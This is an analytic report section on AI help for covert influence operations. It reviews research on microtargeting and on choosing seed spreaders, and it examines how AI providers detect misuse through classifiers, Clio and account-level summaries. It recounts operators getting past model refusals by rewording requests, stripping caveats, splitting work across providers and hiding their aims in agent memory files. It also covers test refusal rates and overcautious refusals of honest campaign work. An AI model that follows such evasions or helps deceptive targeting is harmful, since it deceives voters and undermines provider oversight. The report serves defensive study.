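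### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers comparing tailored messages with different alternatives. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) matched voters with anti-Biden ads and found large gains over ads chosen at random. A campaign that knows which of its ads works best would otherwise show everyone that ad, so it would gain less from matching.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) shows how much the estimated benefit of targeting depends on the comparison. The study matched ads to people's personalities and estimated that going from a typical match to a perfect one would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000, while going from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more. It measured how persuasive people found the ads, which is easier to shift than their opinions. An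 influence operator's realistic alternative to a tailored message is a good general one, which any capable model can write.

The information behind the tailoring also differs. Tappin and colleagues used a statistical model fitted to thousands of people's reactions to the same ads. GPT-4 received only labels such as "Democrat, 52, college degree" and had to infer what would appeal to such a person. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may have misjudged these groups, or reduced them to stereotypes that put readers off. They also suggest that the best argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone.

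If poor information is the problem, asking people directly should help. *When Information Affects Attitudes*, by Velez, Liu and Clifford, describes experiments in which people named the belief most central to their view on an issue. Arguments against that belief changed attitudes more, and for longer, than arguments against another relevant belief. A bottling company that knows a voter opposes the water treaty because of her well would do better to talk to her about wells than about national sovereignty.

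Yet Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's own explanations of their views, and still gained less than a point. The format may explain this, because a voter worried about her well will probably mention it within a few minutes of conversation, and the model can then address it without having her file. Ads, letters and leaflets can't adjust in this way, so advance research should be more useful for them than for chats.

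The models in these experiments are also old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) notes that most earlier studies used older models, and finds that newer ones persuade better than standard campaign ads. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they never concluded personalisation was ineffective, and that their result may be a lower bound. A newer model may well be better at guessing what a 52-year-old Democrat cares about, but it also writes better general messages, so the advantage of targeted messages over general ones could grow or shrink.

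### Choosing whom to approach

Choosing which voters to visit can matter more than choosing what to say to them. Working America, a labour organisation, ran early field experiments to find which voters its canvassers could persuade. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state the group used the results to choose whom to visit, and gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have by relying on polls, experience and intuition.

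The council candidate has 40,000 doors and thirty volunteers. If the volunteers have 3,000 conversations, a gain of that size would come to 168 votes, which could decide a local election. Her gain would probably be smaller, since Working America's result comes from one organisation and one presidential race.

Working America got this information by talking to some voters, leaving similar ones alone and measuring the difference. A model can design such a test and analyse the results, but the test still needs real voters. If the candidate uploads her canvassing list and asks who looks persuadable, she gets an informed guess, which is closer to the intuition that Working America's experiments improved on than to the results of those experiments.

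Testing is expensive even for ads. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) collected 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns had tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 respondents. David Rand, who worked on Tappin and colleagues' study, told MIT News that political campaigns also get worse feedback than shops. A shop learns whether a customer bought the product, while a campaign rarely learns how anyone voted. Getting feedback is even harder for a covert operator, because surveying the people it has deceived might expose it.

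### Choosing people to start with

An operator who wants a story to spread by word of mouth has to decide whom to tell first. Choosing the people with the most contacts can waste effort because their contacts may overlap. If two popular barbers have the same customers, telling the second barber reaches almost nobody new. A choir leader with fewer contacts may add more people if none of those contacts visits either barber.

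Computer scientists use the term *influence maximisation* for the problem of choosing the starters who will spread a message to the most people. The best-known treatment is *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003), which assumes that the planner knows who is connected to whom and how likely each person is to pass something on. Even with that information, finding the exact best set of starters takes too long for large networks, but a simple method does nearly as well. The planner first picks the person who would add the most people, then the person who would add the most beyond the first, and so on.

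Kempe and colleagues proved that this method achieves at least about 63% of the best possible spread. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a new starter adds less when there are already many others. Suppose the planner can choose ten starters, and the best ten would reach 1,000 people. At each step, some available person must close at least a tenth of the remaining gap. After ten steps the gap is at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its original size, so the method reaches at least 650 people. With more starters, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or 63%. In practice the method often does much better. In one version of a simulation on a network of physicists who had written papers together, it reached about 18% more people than starting with the best-connected physicists.

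The guarantee doesn't show that the planner's map is right or that stories really spread this way. Watts and Dodds, in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007), simulated the spread of opinions and found that very influential people were seldom the main cause of large cascades. It mattered more that there were enough easily influenced people to keep a cascade going. If the fishing guide's followers don't care about the treaty, his popularity won't make them repeat what he says about it.

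Real cascades are also difficult to predict. In *Everyone's an Influencer* (2011), Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues traced 74 million chains of shared links among 1.6 million Twitter users. Users with many followers and a record of being shared produced the largest cascades on average, but the researchers couldn't reliably predict which user or link would do so. They calculated that, under many plausible assumptions about price, paying many ordinary users would be better value than paying a few highly influential ones. An influencer ranking may therefore be right on average but a poor guide to whom to hire for one campaign.

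#### Adding random starters

Carefully choosing who first spreads a message may also be less useful than choosing a few more people at random. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi showed that in several standard models of how information spreads, starting with a slightly larger random group can reach more people than starting with the best possible smaller group. They proved this for large classes of random networks and found the same in simulations on several real networks.

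An invented example shows why. A town has 1,000 residents, 600 of whom talk to one another constantly. If a story gets into this group, all 600 hear it. Otherwise it dies out. The best-placed resident has a 70% chance of getting a story into the group, compared with 30% for a resident chosen at random.

| Starters | Chance the story gets in | Average audience |
|---|---|---|
| Best-placed resident | 70% | 420 |
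| 1 random resident | 30% | 180 |
| 2 random residents | 51% | 306 |
| 3 random residents | 66% | 394 |
| 4 random residents | 76% | 456 |

Four random residents have a 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, chance of success, since the story fails only if all four fail. That is higher than the chance for the best-placed resident alone, so mapping the town saves the operator at most three extra approaches. If each approach costs $50, the map is worth at most $150.

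A covert operator also risks exposure each time it approaches someone. If the bottling company has to tell every starter what it is doing, any of the four might talk to a reporter. A map that lets it use one starter instead of four is then worth more than $150. The map is also worth more than that when starters are expensive, as with the well-known commentators whom RT's employees secretly funded.

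Akbarpour and colleagues' result also depends on how a message spreads. People may repeat gossip after hearing it once, but many won't take up something costly or risky until several people they know have done so. Choosing starters at random works badly in that case, because they are scattered and few people hear from two of them. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021), by Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, compared ways of choosing the first farmers to learn a new planting technique in 200 villages in Malawi. Most farmers needed to learn from more than one person before they tried it, and choosing starters from a network map could do better than leaving the choice to a government adviser. Network mapping may therefore help an operator more with getting people to join a protest than with spreading a rumour about one.

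### What public health trials found

Health workers have tested these ideas in real communities, where they openly recruit people to spread useful advice. In *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* (2015), Kim, Hwong and colleagues gave selected residents of 32 Honduran villages vouchers to share for multivitamins and for chlorine to purify water. They selected residents at random in some villages and those most often named as friends in others. In a third group of villages, they asked random residents to name a friend and selected the friend.

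The best-connected residents did no better as starters than random ones. Starting with the named friends raised use of the vitamin vouchers by about 12 percentage points over random starters, but made no clear difference for chlorine. This method works without a map of who knows whom, because people with many friends are more likely to be named. Airoldi and Christakis later used it for health education in 176 Honduran villages, and found that it reduced the number of households they had to teach to reach a given level of uptake.

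*Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019), by Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, describes a trial in more than 500 Indian villages. In some villages, the researchers asked residents who was good at spreading news and gave those people reminders about vaccination clinics to pass on. About a fifth more children were vaccinated there than in villages where random residents got the reminders. The charity with the blood-pressure campaign could likewise find its barbers and choir leader by asking a dozen older men, without using a model.

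The best evidence that computer analysis can help comes from a trial in an American city. Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, in *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth experiencing homelessness* (2021), enrolled 713 homeless young people and trained some of them to encourage their friends to use condoms and get tested for HIV. Risky behaviour fell significantly in the wider group when an algorithm chose these peer leaders, but not when staff followed the usual practice of choosing the young people with the most friends.

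The trial shows that ranking people by popularity can miss most of the benefit, but not that a chatbot could do as well as the algorithm, which was specialised software using a network the researchers had collected. An operator abroad would attract attention by asking a dozen villagers whom they listen to, and might have a model read their group chats instead.

### From open experiments to covert campaigns

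In nearly all the persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to read a message or hold a conversation, whereas an influence operation has to attract people's attention itself. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much difference that makes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

In one experiment, 3,160 American voters spent four weeks using a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

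The hidden persuasion failed partly because it seldom happened. Four in ten of the people assigned to it never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics. In a typical conversation, the sentences about basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. But participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject weren't more persuaded. Lack of personal information was hardly the problem, since the chatbot knew which side each person was on and many participants had imported their preferences from another AI service.

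A fake local who comments in a thread is in much the same position as this chatbot. But the small effect doesn't apply to a fake friend who writes to one person for weeks, because they can have the long conversation that the open version provided.

One covert experiment compared tailored with untailored messages. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments under invented identities on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users ask others to challenge their opinions and mark the comments that change their minds. For some comments, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. According to the researchers' draft, 18% of these tailored comments changed the poster's mind, against 17% of untailored ones. Both did far better than ordinary users' comments. The researchers decided not to publish after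 the forum's moderators and users objected to the deception. The success rates are unusually high because users there want to be challenged, but the comparison suggests that tailoring adds as little to hidden persuasion as to open persuasion.

Knowing about the tailoring may not make much difference either. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) showed people ads fitted to their personality, along with pop-up warnings. The ads kept their persuasive advantage in three studies. This gives some reason to expect that results from open experiments on tailoring apply to hidden campaigns, and to doubt that disclosure alone would protect the people who receive the candidate's two hundred different leaflets.

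Aggarwal et al. (2023) concluded from a field experiment that even big digital advertising campaigns in presidential elections probably make only a modest difference to who votes. A mass operation would therefore lose few votes if providers restricted help with tailoring. A provider that wanted to weaken mass persuasion would achieve more by limiting fact-heavy persuasive conversations.

### A few named people

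Averages over thousands of people can hide large effects on a few. Hackenburg and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.43 points from personalisation, which is also what they would have found if it had moved one person in seventy by 30 points and had no effect on anyone else. They don't report such a pattern, and it wouldn't matter to a mass campaign. But it would matter a great deal to an operator trying to influence thirty legislative aides if two or three of them were that sensitive to the right approach.

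The operator would also know far more about the targets than the experimenters did. The UAE-linked operator's files on members of the European Parliament were much more detailed than a list of age, gender and party. No published experiment tests how much such a file helps in persuading an official, and running one ethically would be difficult.

Fraud offers a rough comparison. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers. When a model researched each person online and wrote the email, 54% clicked on the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. Only 12% clicked on the link in a generic phishing email. Like the randomly chosen political ads, the generic emails were a weak baseline, so some of the gap must be due to better writing. It also takes much less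 persuasion to get someone to click on a link than to change a vote in parliament.

Persuasion experiments are of little use for understanding pressure on dissidents, because the operator usually wants to frighten or silence the target rather than persuade her. A good general message about taxes can work almost as well as a tailored one, but an operator who wants to threaten an exile or impersonate her friend needs to know where her parents live or which friend's account she would trust. If that information is wrong, the threat or the impersonation fails.

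Network mapping also matters more when the operator needs to reach a particular person. Picking people at random to start a story is a good substitute for choosing them carefully only when the operator doesn't mind who hears it. If one committee chair can delay the water treaty, and she takes advice on water from a single retired engineer, the company gains nothing by approaching four random residents.

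A human researcher could find the engineer too, so how much a model adds depends on the number of targets. Suppose a useful file takes eight hours to compile by hand. Files on thirty aides would take one person six weeks, which most funded operations could pay for. Files on 3,000 activists would take one person about twelve years, and a model might do most of that work in days. A model therefore probably helps most when an operator wants to target thousands of people individually, as a security service watching a diaspora might.

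## Whether providers can recognise analytic help

Providers can recognise analytic help when the same customer also asks for something plainly deceptive, but there is little evidence that they can otherwise. In all 15 published influence operations that got analytic help, the operators also wanted content. The purpose of a request for invented reporters is far easier to recognise than that of a request to sort voters.

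### The traces each kind of help leaves

Operators have to publish propaganda for it to work, so outsiders can find it and the provider can match it to a prompt, as OpenAI did with Rybar's comments. On 11 September 2025, LKM's supposedly independent news sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another, which Anthropic saw as a sign of coordination. A reader with no access to Claude could have noticed this too. Light editing doesn't always hide a match. Operators in the campaign for the alleged cult leader Rudnev removed the long dashes from an article before publishing it, but OpenAI still recognised the rest.

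A ranked list or a campaign plan leaves far fewer traces outside the provider.

| Who might find a trace | Content help | Analytic help |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | The request and the text | The request and the answer |
| A social media company | The posts and the accounts behind them | Only indirect effects, such as whom the accounts contact |
| An outside researcher | Published text to search for and compare | Usually nothing, unless someone leaks the files |

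Some analytic help produces no text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial network in which Claude decided whether more than a hundred fake accounts should like, share, comment on or ignore particular posts. A platform that sees one of these likes can't tell that a model chose it.

Outsiders who want to investigate the analysis therefore depend on the provider. The Malaysian election platform's fake accounts and news site were public, but its voter profiles weren't. The Star's *MCMC seeks details from Anthropic over alleged AI use in political manipulation* (2026) reported on 18 November that Malaysia's communications regulator was seeking more information from Anthropic. Five days later, Morden's *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026) reported that the regulator was still waiting for a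 reply and its investigation had made no progress.

Anthropic is more confident about its own detection, and says that signs of planning and target selection often let it stop an operation before launch. Its best example is the system for classifying social media users in Iran and the Gulf, which was still a pilot when Anthropic banned the account. But that operator was also writing posts for invented people, so Anthropic may not have detected it through the analysis. Anthropic's report doesn't list the signals or estimate how many operations its systems miss. Anthropic has good reason to keep the signals secret, since operators can read the report too, but outsiders must therefore take much of the claim on trust.

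### Signals in a request, a conversation and an account

A single request sometimes contains all the evidence a provider needs. For example, the operator in Bangladesh connected to Claude through a program called "fake_news_3.py". Requests for analysis usually reveal less, though the data can be suspicious. A table that groups Iranians by arrest history is hard to explain as market research, but almost anyone could have a table of voters' ages, districts and worries about water bills.

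Over a whole conversation, a provider can also see how a customer responds to an objection. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in a scheme for scoring radio staff in the Central African Republic, the operator gave it a neutral label and kept scoring. BBS, the company behind the Malaysian platform, negotiated milder wording after refusals and kept building the same thing. Honest users also rephrase requests that a model has misunderstood, so rewording is weak evidence of deception unless the model has already identified a deceptive aim.

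An account's history gives the provider more to work with:

- *Stated aims.* One Chinese user told ChatGPT that the social media accounts he or she ran were a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters, as OpenAI reports.
- *Hidden sponsorship.* The operator linked to the United Arab Emirates had Claude ghost-write testimony for two speakers at the United Nations, with restrictions to keep the UAE out of both speeches.
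- *Fake personas.* Users in China wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in the voices of Americans.
- *Links to known actors.* The user who wanted to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister also described a website that OpenAI had tied to a Chinese influence operation in 2024.

Most such signs have innocent explanations when they appear alone. An exile may use a VPN for safety, and a translator writes in one language for readers of another.

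A case that OpenAI calls "Silver Lining Playbook" shows how much an investigator can learn from an account's history when many of the requests are for research. It was probably an attempt to recruit informants rather than an influence operation, but the problem of recognising it is the same. Users who were probably in China asked ChatGPT how many federal employees worked in each American state, which states had the most federal agencies, and where finance professionals talked online. They also had it draft emails inviting state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations.

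OpenAI acknowledged that some of these requests resembled ordinary recruitment, but it found them suspicious when taken together. The users claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote in the characters typical of mainland China, hid their location, and wanted software that would swap their faces on live video. OpenAI banned the accounts, although this history didn't prove what the requests were for and OpenAI couldn't establish whether anyone had sent the emails.

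### How providers have found operations

Classifiers are the quickest method, but they can wrongly flag personal details as surveillance. *Clio* (2024), a paper on the Anthropic system of that name, reports that the company's classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain the sort of information used to target and track people. The classifiers also flagged harmless programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Newer classifiers have probably improved, but canvassing lists, which are full of personal details, would be an obvious source of similar errors.

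Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, looks for patterns across many accounts by using a model to summarise conversations and then grouping similar ones. It once found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. The same method could expose an operator who spreads similar audience research over many accounts. It is little use against one account with one careful plan, because the system can't pick out rare behaviour, as *Clio* acknowledges.

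A second kind of summary follows one user over time. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers, and a single click can't settle which. Their method has three steps:

1. A model reduces each exchange to a short summary of what the user seemed to want and what happened.
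2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, describes the overall pattern and cites the exchanges that support its description.
3. If the pattern looks harmful, a person checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

Human raters judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm was involved. Sumers and colleagues also found the reports on whole accounts highly reliable, but said their quality was harder to measure and gave no comparable figure. Anthropic's investigators used this method alongside Clio and classifiers to examine the network whose likes and shares Claude had managed.

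People also find operations by following up earlier cases and tips. Anthropic credits its "internal detections" for two of the nine operations it described in September 2026, its own investigations for five, and outside tips for the other two. Researchers at All Eyes On Wagner alerted Anthropic to the radio operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI told it about the Kenyan operator. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to the Russian account that wrote articles for the fictitious Dr Manuel Godsin.

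Both outside tips to Anthropic led to operations that used Claude mainly for content. The company itself found all four operations that got substantial analytic help from Claude. One would expect this if outsiders see only what operators publish. But six cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic doesn't say whether requests for analysis or requests for content first drew its attention to the four.

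### The Kenyan marketer

A single operator in Kenya used Claude to write tweets praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claiming that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator told Claude to make the tweets look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Under a marketing persona, the operator used the same template, word for word, for retail brands, turning one advertisement into a batch of seemingly unprompted tweets with a link in every fifth.

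Anthropic thinks this fits a common pattern in Kenya, where agencies pay local influencers to manipulate public discussion. It found no evidence that the government was involved, and doesn't know who the operator was.

In this case the deception was visible in the prompts for both the brands and the political work. Requests for analysis for the same clients would have been harder to judge. If the operator had asked which households were angriest about electricity prices, the question would have looked like ordinary agency work. A provider that trusted marketing accounts would have missed it, and one that distrusted them would have flagged many honest agencies. A mixture of commercial and political work is not a reliable sign of deception either. The company that apparently ran the Russian operation "Stop News" also wrote advertisements for businesses, according to OpenAI, but many honest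 agencies work for both businesses and political parties.

How Anthropic found the operator is also discouraging. It began investigating after OpenAI passed on information about a banned actor who had returned to OpenAI's platform. If Anthropic needed a tip to find someone who openly asked for fake public opinion, it would probably not have noticed a question about electricity prices.

### The Malaysian cover story

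BBS presented its Malaysian platform as a defensive tool for cyber intelligence and countering disinformation. This was a good cover for voter profiling because defenders do similar analysis. A team protecting an election from rumours about race or religion would need to know which constituencies were most vulnerable to them. It might also map suspicious accounts and track the stories they spread.

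The rest of the platform didn't fit a defensive purpose. BBS's software ran fake accounts of its own, the kind a defender would want to find, and made each look established before use. A control on its dashboard set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million views on a politician's account. Claude also identified one of the platform's dossiers as political defamation.

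If BBS had used Claude only for the voter profiling, Anthropic would have had much less reason to doubt the cover story. Even if Anthropic had asked for proof of a legitimate client, BBS could have named a respectable prospective client, because it was pursuing a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator.

### How many flagged users would be innocent

Even a fairly accurate rule will flag mostly innocent people if influence operators are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people ask a model for audience analysis in a month, and 100 of them are running influence operations. The provider could flag people for a single suspicious request, or wait until an account shows several signs.

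| | Single-request rule | Account-level rule |
|---|---|---|
| Operators flagged | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Share of innocent users flagged | 2% | 0.01% |
| Innocent users flagged | 19,998 | 100 |
| Innocent share of everyone flagged | 99.6% | 62.5% |

Innocent users outnumber operators by about 10,000 to one, so the single-request rule flags 250 innocent people for every operator. The account-level rule flags fewer than two innocent people for every operator. If each account takes an hour to review and a reviewer works 160 hours a month, the single-request rule requires about 125 reviewers and the account-level rule requires one.

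The account-level rule misses twice as many operators, and its advantage depends on flagging very few innocent users. If it flagged even 0.1% of them, it would flag about 1,000 innocent users along with the same 60 operators, so 94% of flagged users would be innocent.

The rule would also catch fewer operators who want only analysis, because their accounts contain no fake personas or invented comments. If it caught 10 of the 100 operators instead of 60 and still flagged 100 innocent users, 91% of the flagged users would be innocent. The provider could loosen the rule to catch more operators, but that would also flag more campaign consultants and researchers.

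A 62.5% share of innocent accounts may be acceptable for choosing which accounts a person should review, but it would be far too high for automatic bans. When Anthropic published *Clio*, it didn't automatically ban anyone based on Clio's groups alone.

A ban on the task avoids the calculation because even people with harmless motives break the rule. A council candidate who asks which voters should get her leaflet about parking has broken OpenAI's rule whatever her motives, so flagging her isn't a mistake.

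### The privacy cost of closer monitoring

To judge over time whether a political user is compiling files on other people, a provider has to keep and examine that user's requests, which creates a file on the user. That file could include a tenants' group's whole strategy against a landlord, or the names of an exiled journalist's sources.

Anthropic protects privacy much more strictly when it studies how people use Claude than when it enforces its rules. Outside researchers get only descriptions of groups with a minimum number of users. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from such results and failed. For safety work, which the Imperial test didn't cover, Anthropic drops the minimum group sizes and can link results to individual accounts, according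 to *Clio*, though only a small number of authorised staff may see them.

Stronger privacy protections also create gaps in monitoring. At the time of *Clio*, Anthropic excluded some trusted organisations from this analysis because it had agreed not to retain their data. This kind of check would have missed an influence operator inside one of them.

Summaries can also make innocent people look guilty. Anthropic warns that its descriptions of groups of conversations sometimes "assume the worst", partly because its instructions slightly favour descriptions of clear harm. If researchers tell Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, so Anthropic advises them to allow "nothing notable" as an answer. The warning is about research, but a summary of one account could go wrong in the same way, for example by describing a charity that arranges lifts to polling stations as a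 user who "compiles lists of vulnerable voters".

Governments may also want these records. Malaysia's regulator asked Anthropic about an apparent attempt to manipulate the country's citizens, but a government could make a similar request about an opposition party's campaign plans. A provider can reduce this risk by reading an account closely only after it finds a specific warning sign and by deleting the summaries soon afterwards. But early research for an operation may produce no warning sign, and the provider may need the old records once a platform exposes the fake accounts.

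### When agents do the work

AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, may leave better evidence than people who type one question at a time. The UAE-linked operator gave Claude a file describing the mission and reused it across hundreds of sessions. Such a file can reveal the purpose of an otherwise ordinary request to profile a politician, and it can help investigators connect accounts. The MEK-linked operators didn't share account infrastructure, but they used the same playbook in every workspace of their shared agent platform.

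On the other hand, operators who use agents make fewer careless remarks. The Iranian propaganda workers revealed their employers while talking to Claude, whereas the MEK-linked agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. Anthropic says operators increasingly put their instructions in permanent memory files instead of individual prompts. If those files contain only neutral instructions, a provider may see thousands of routine steps and no statement of their purpose.

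Summaries of long sessions can also lose evidence. Sumers and colleagues designed theirs to reduce up to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, to a few hundred, so a single line naming a hidden client could easily disappear. The provider can summarise a session in smaller pieces, but it then has to recognise that a voter file in one piece and fake accounts in another belong to the same plan.

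An operation can also split its work between companies. OpenAI found that the Russian operator behind Dr Godsin asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. An agent could likewise analyse voters with one provider's model and run fake accounts with another's, so that neither provider saw the whole operation. Tips like the one about Kenya would then be more valuable, but the company that saw only the voter analysis might have nothing suspicious to report.

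## What happens when a model refuses

A refusal stops an operator only if the operator can't rephrase the request, switch to another model or do the work by hand. OpenAI and Anthropic have described what some operators did after a refusal, and most of them carried on. In the best-documented case, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign that was apparently running about two weeks later.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

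In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. According to OpenAI, the request came after she publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

The user proposed six themes and wanted ChatGPT to help turn them into a plan. Five were hostile or divisive: general criticism of Takaichi, her position on immigrants, the cost of living, her supposed far-right leanings, and American tariffs, a theme meant to draw attention away from Japan's relations with China. The sixth was praise for conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user also proposed fake identities, so the deception was clear from the request. ChatGPT refused to give advice, and the user stopped writing for a while.

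At the end of October, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report covered the first five themes but left out Inner Mongolia. It also included a claim that the operators had asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support.

OpenAI searched for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found it on X, Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, mostly on accounts created in late October. The memes posted with the hashtag didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI also found a YouTube channel that had posted the same video of Takaichi three times, to almost no audience.

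The hashtag, which meant roughly "right-wing symbiont", was slightly awkward Japanese. In November, accounts began posting the same memes with a more idiomatic version. ChatGPT could probably have fixed the wording in October, so the refusal may have delayed the improved hashtag by a few weeks. But fixing it would have been help with language, and the user had asked for help with strategy.

### What the refusal changed

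The user already had the themes, so ChatGPT would only have been improving an existing plan. The campaign then followed the user's draft closely. Either the operators thought the draft was good enough, or they got help elsewhere.

The user claimed that colleagues were using locally run Chinese models, but OpenAI does not report any link between these models and the plan against Takaichi. The operators went ahead without ChatGPT, but nobody outside the operation knows whether they used another model instead.

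The operators' lack of an audience is a more likely cause of the campaign's failure than the refusal, since the same unit's other posts did about as badly.

The refusal didn't cause much delay either. The YouTube channel and several other accounts appeared on or around 27 October, at most two weeks after the request, and the operators would have needed some of that time to open accounts and make memes anyway.

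### What OpenAI learned from the account

The user's status reports revealed far more than the request for a plan did. They mentioned over 100 tactics and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms, much of it aimed at Chinese dissidents. In one incident the user described, operators posed as American immigration officials and warned a dissident that his or her public statements had broken the law. In another, they forged documents from an American county court to try to get a social media company to remove content.

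The hashtag also helped OpenAI connect the campaign with older harassment. One X account that used it in November had previously been active for only a few days in January, when it insulted the dissident known as Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. Some of the user's reports included claims that harassment had made dissidents post less or give up entirely. OpenAI couldn't verify all of this, but targets of such harassment have good reason to want to know about it.

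If OpenAI had closed the account on the day of the refusal, it would have missed the status report at the end of October and might never have found the campaign. OpenAI doesn't say whether its investigators were already watching the account in October or reconstructed the campaign later from stored conversations, so it may have got this information by luck.

Leaving the account open also meant that ChatGPT kept editing paperwork for people who harassed dissidents. Improving the prose of an internal report probably did little extra harm, but leaving an account open would be much harder to defend if its owner were using the model to compile files on those dissidents. Refusing harmful requests while investigators study the account reduces this problem, as long as the model recognises them.

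A refusal can also put an operator on guard. The Takaichi user wrote as frankly afterwards as before, but others have been more careful.

### Operators who changed their requests

Anthropic reports that when Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, the Russian operator attributed claims to anonymous sources instead. The propaganda continued, but Claude hadn't named anyone in an accusation that could have led to an arrest or worse. For the people concerned, this may be the most valuable refusal in any of the published cases.

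Refusals were less effective against BBS, the company behind the Malaysian platform. Claude objected to, among other things, language that openly suggested a psychological operation, and BBS softened its wording and kept building. When a model objects to a phrase but still helps with the task, the operator mainly learns which phrases to avoid.

Warnings were even less effective than refusals. In one case involving Russian state media, Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

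A model can also answer part of a request. In June 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese user who wanted a concept for a system that would monitor "key persons" on social media and send risk notifications. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but gave no ideas for collecting it. The answer left out the most sensitive part, though such a system also needs storage. In a second Chinese operation from the same month, ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Teacher Li but still gave the operators plenty of other material, including comments about data centres and electricity prices.

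### How often models refuse in tests

Published cases can't show how often models refuse, because providers choose which cases to describe. Tests give a better idea, but they have mostly measured something other than analytic help.

In Anthropic's April 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to almost all of the 600 single prompts about elections. In longer conversations that imitated the tactics of influence operators, Opus responded inappropriately 6% of the time and Sonnet 10%.

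Those longer conversations are closer to how operators work, and an operator can also try again. If each conversation had an independent 6% chance of producing improper help, an operator who started ten would have about a 46% chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰) of getting it at least once. The real figure could differ, partly because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse a similar one. Each attempt also gives the provider another chance to detect the account through monitoring.

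In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a new set of 120 safety-test conversations, running each of twelve scenarios ten times. Simulated users gradually pushed for more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "psychographic voter targeting," which sorts people by personality and values, as one of the scenarios. Others included code for cloning the voices of elected officials and packaging invented election claims as viral content.

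Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of the 120 conversations, but Anthropic published no separate figure for the ten that involved voter targeting. A model could have failed all ten, handled the other 110 perfectly and scored 92%, so the overall score is almost no evidence of whether Opus 5 refuses to sort voters.

The other recent Claude models scored between 87% and 93%, with margins of error too wide to rank them. Adding Claude's standing instructions from Anthropic's consumer app made no consistent difference. Sonnet 5 fell from 91% to 87%, and Opus 4.8 rose from 90% to 93%.

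Anthropic also observed that Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 at noticing when a harmless-looking part of a request could serve a harmful purpose. A model needs this skill to recognise when its analysis would help a deceptive campaign. But Anthropic's example is about content. Opus 5 declined to write tweets reacting to a debate in the voices of fictional people because the tweets could serve as templates for fake grassroots support.

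Anthropic's rules have also changed since the test. In July its policy still banned targeting voters by their individual profiles, so the model was supposed to refuse even an honest campaign. Under the rules in force since November, refusing to sort the council candidate's canvassing list would be overcautious. Anyone scoring models on voter targeting would now have to distinguish her from an operator who wants the same list sorted for fifty fake local personas.

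In a 2024 experiment on Europe's farmers' protests, Haiduchyk and colleagues met refusals only when they asked models to write the messages. This is the closest thing to a separate comparison of analysis and writing, but the models are now very old, and one experiment can't establish that the pattern still holds.

### Tests of whole campaigns

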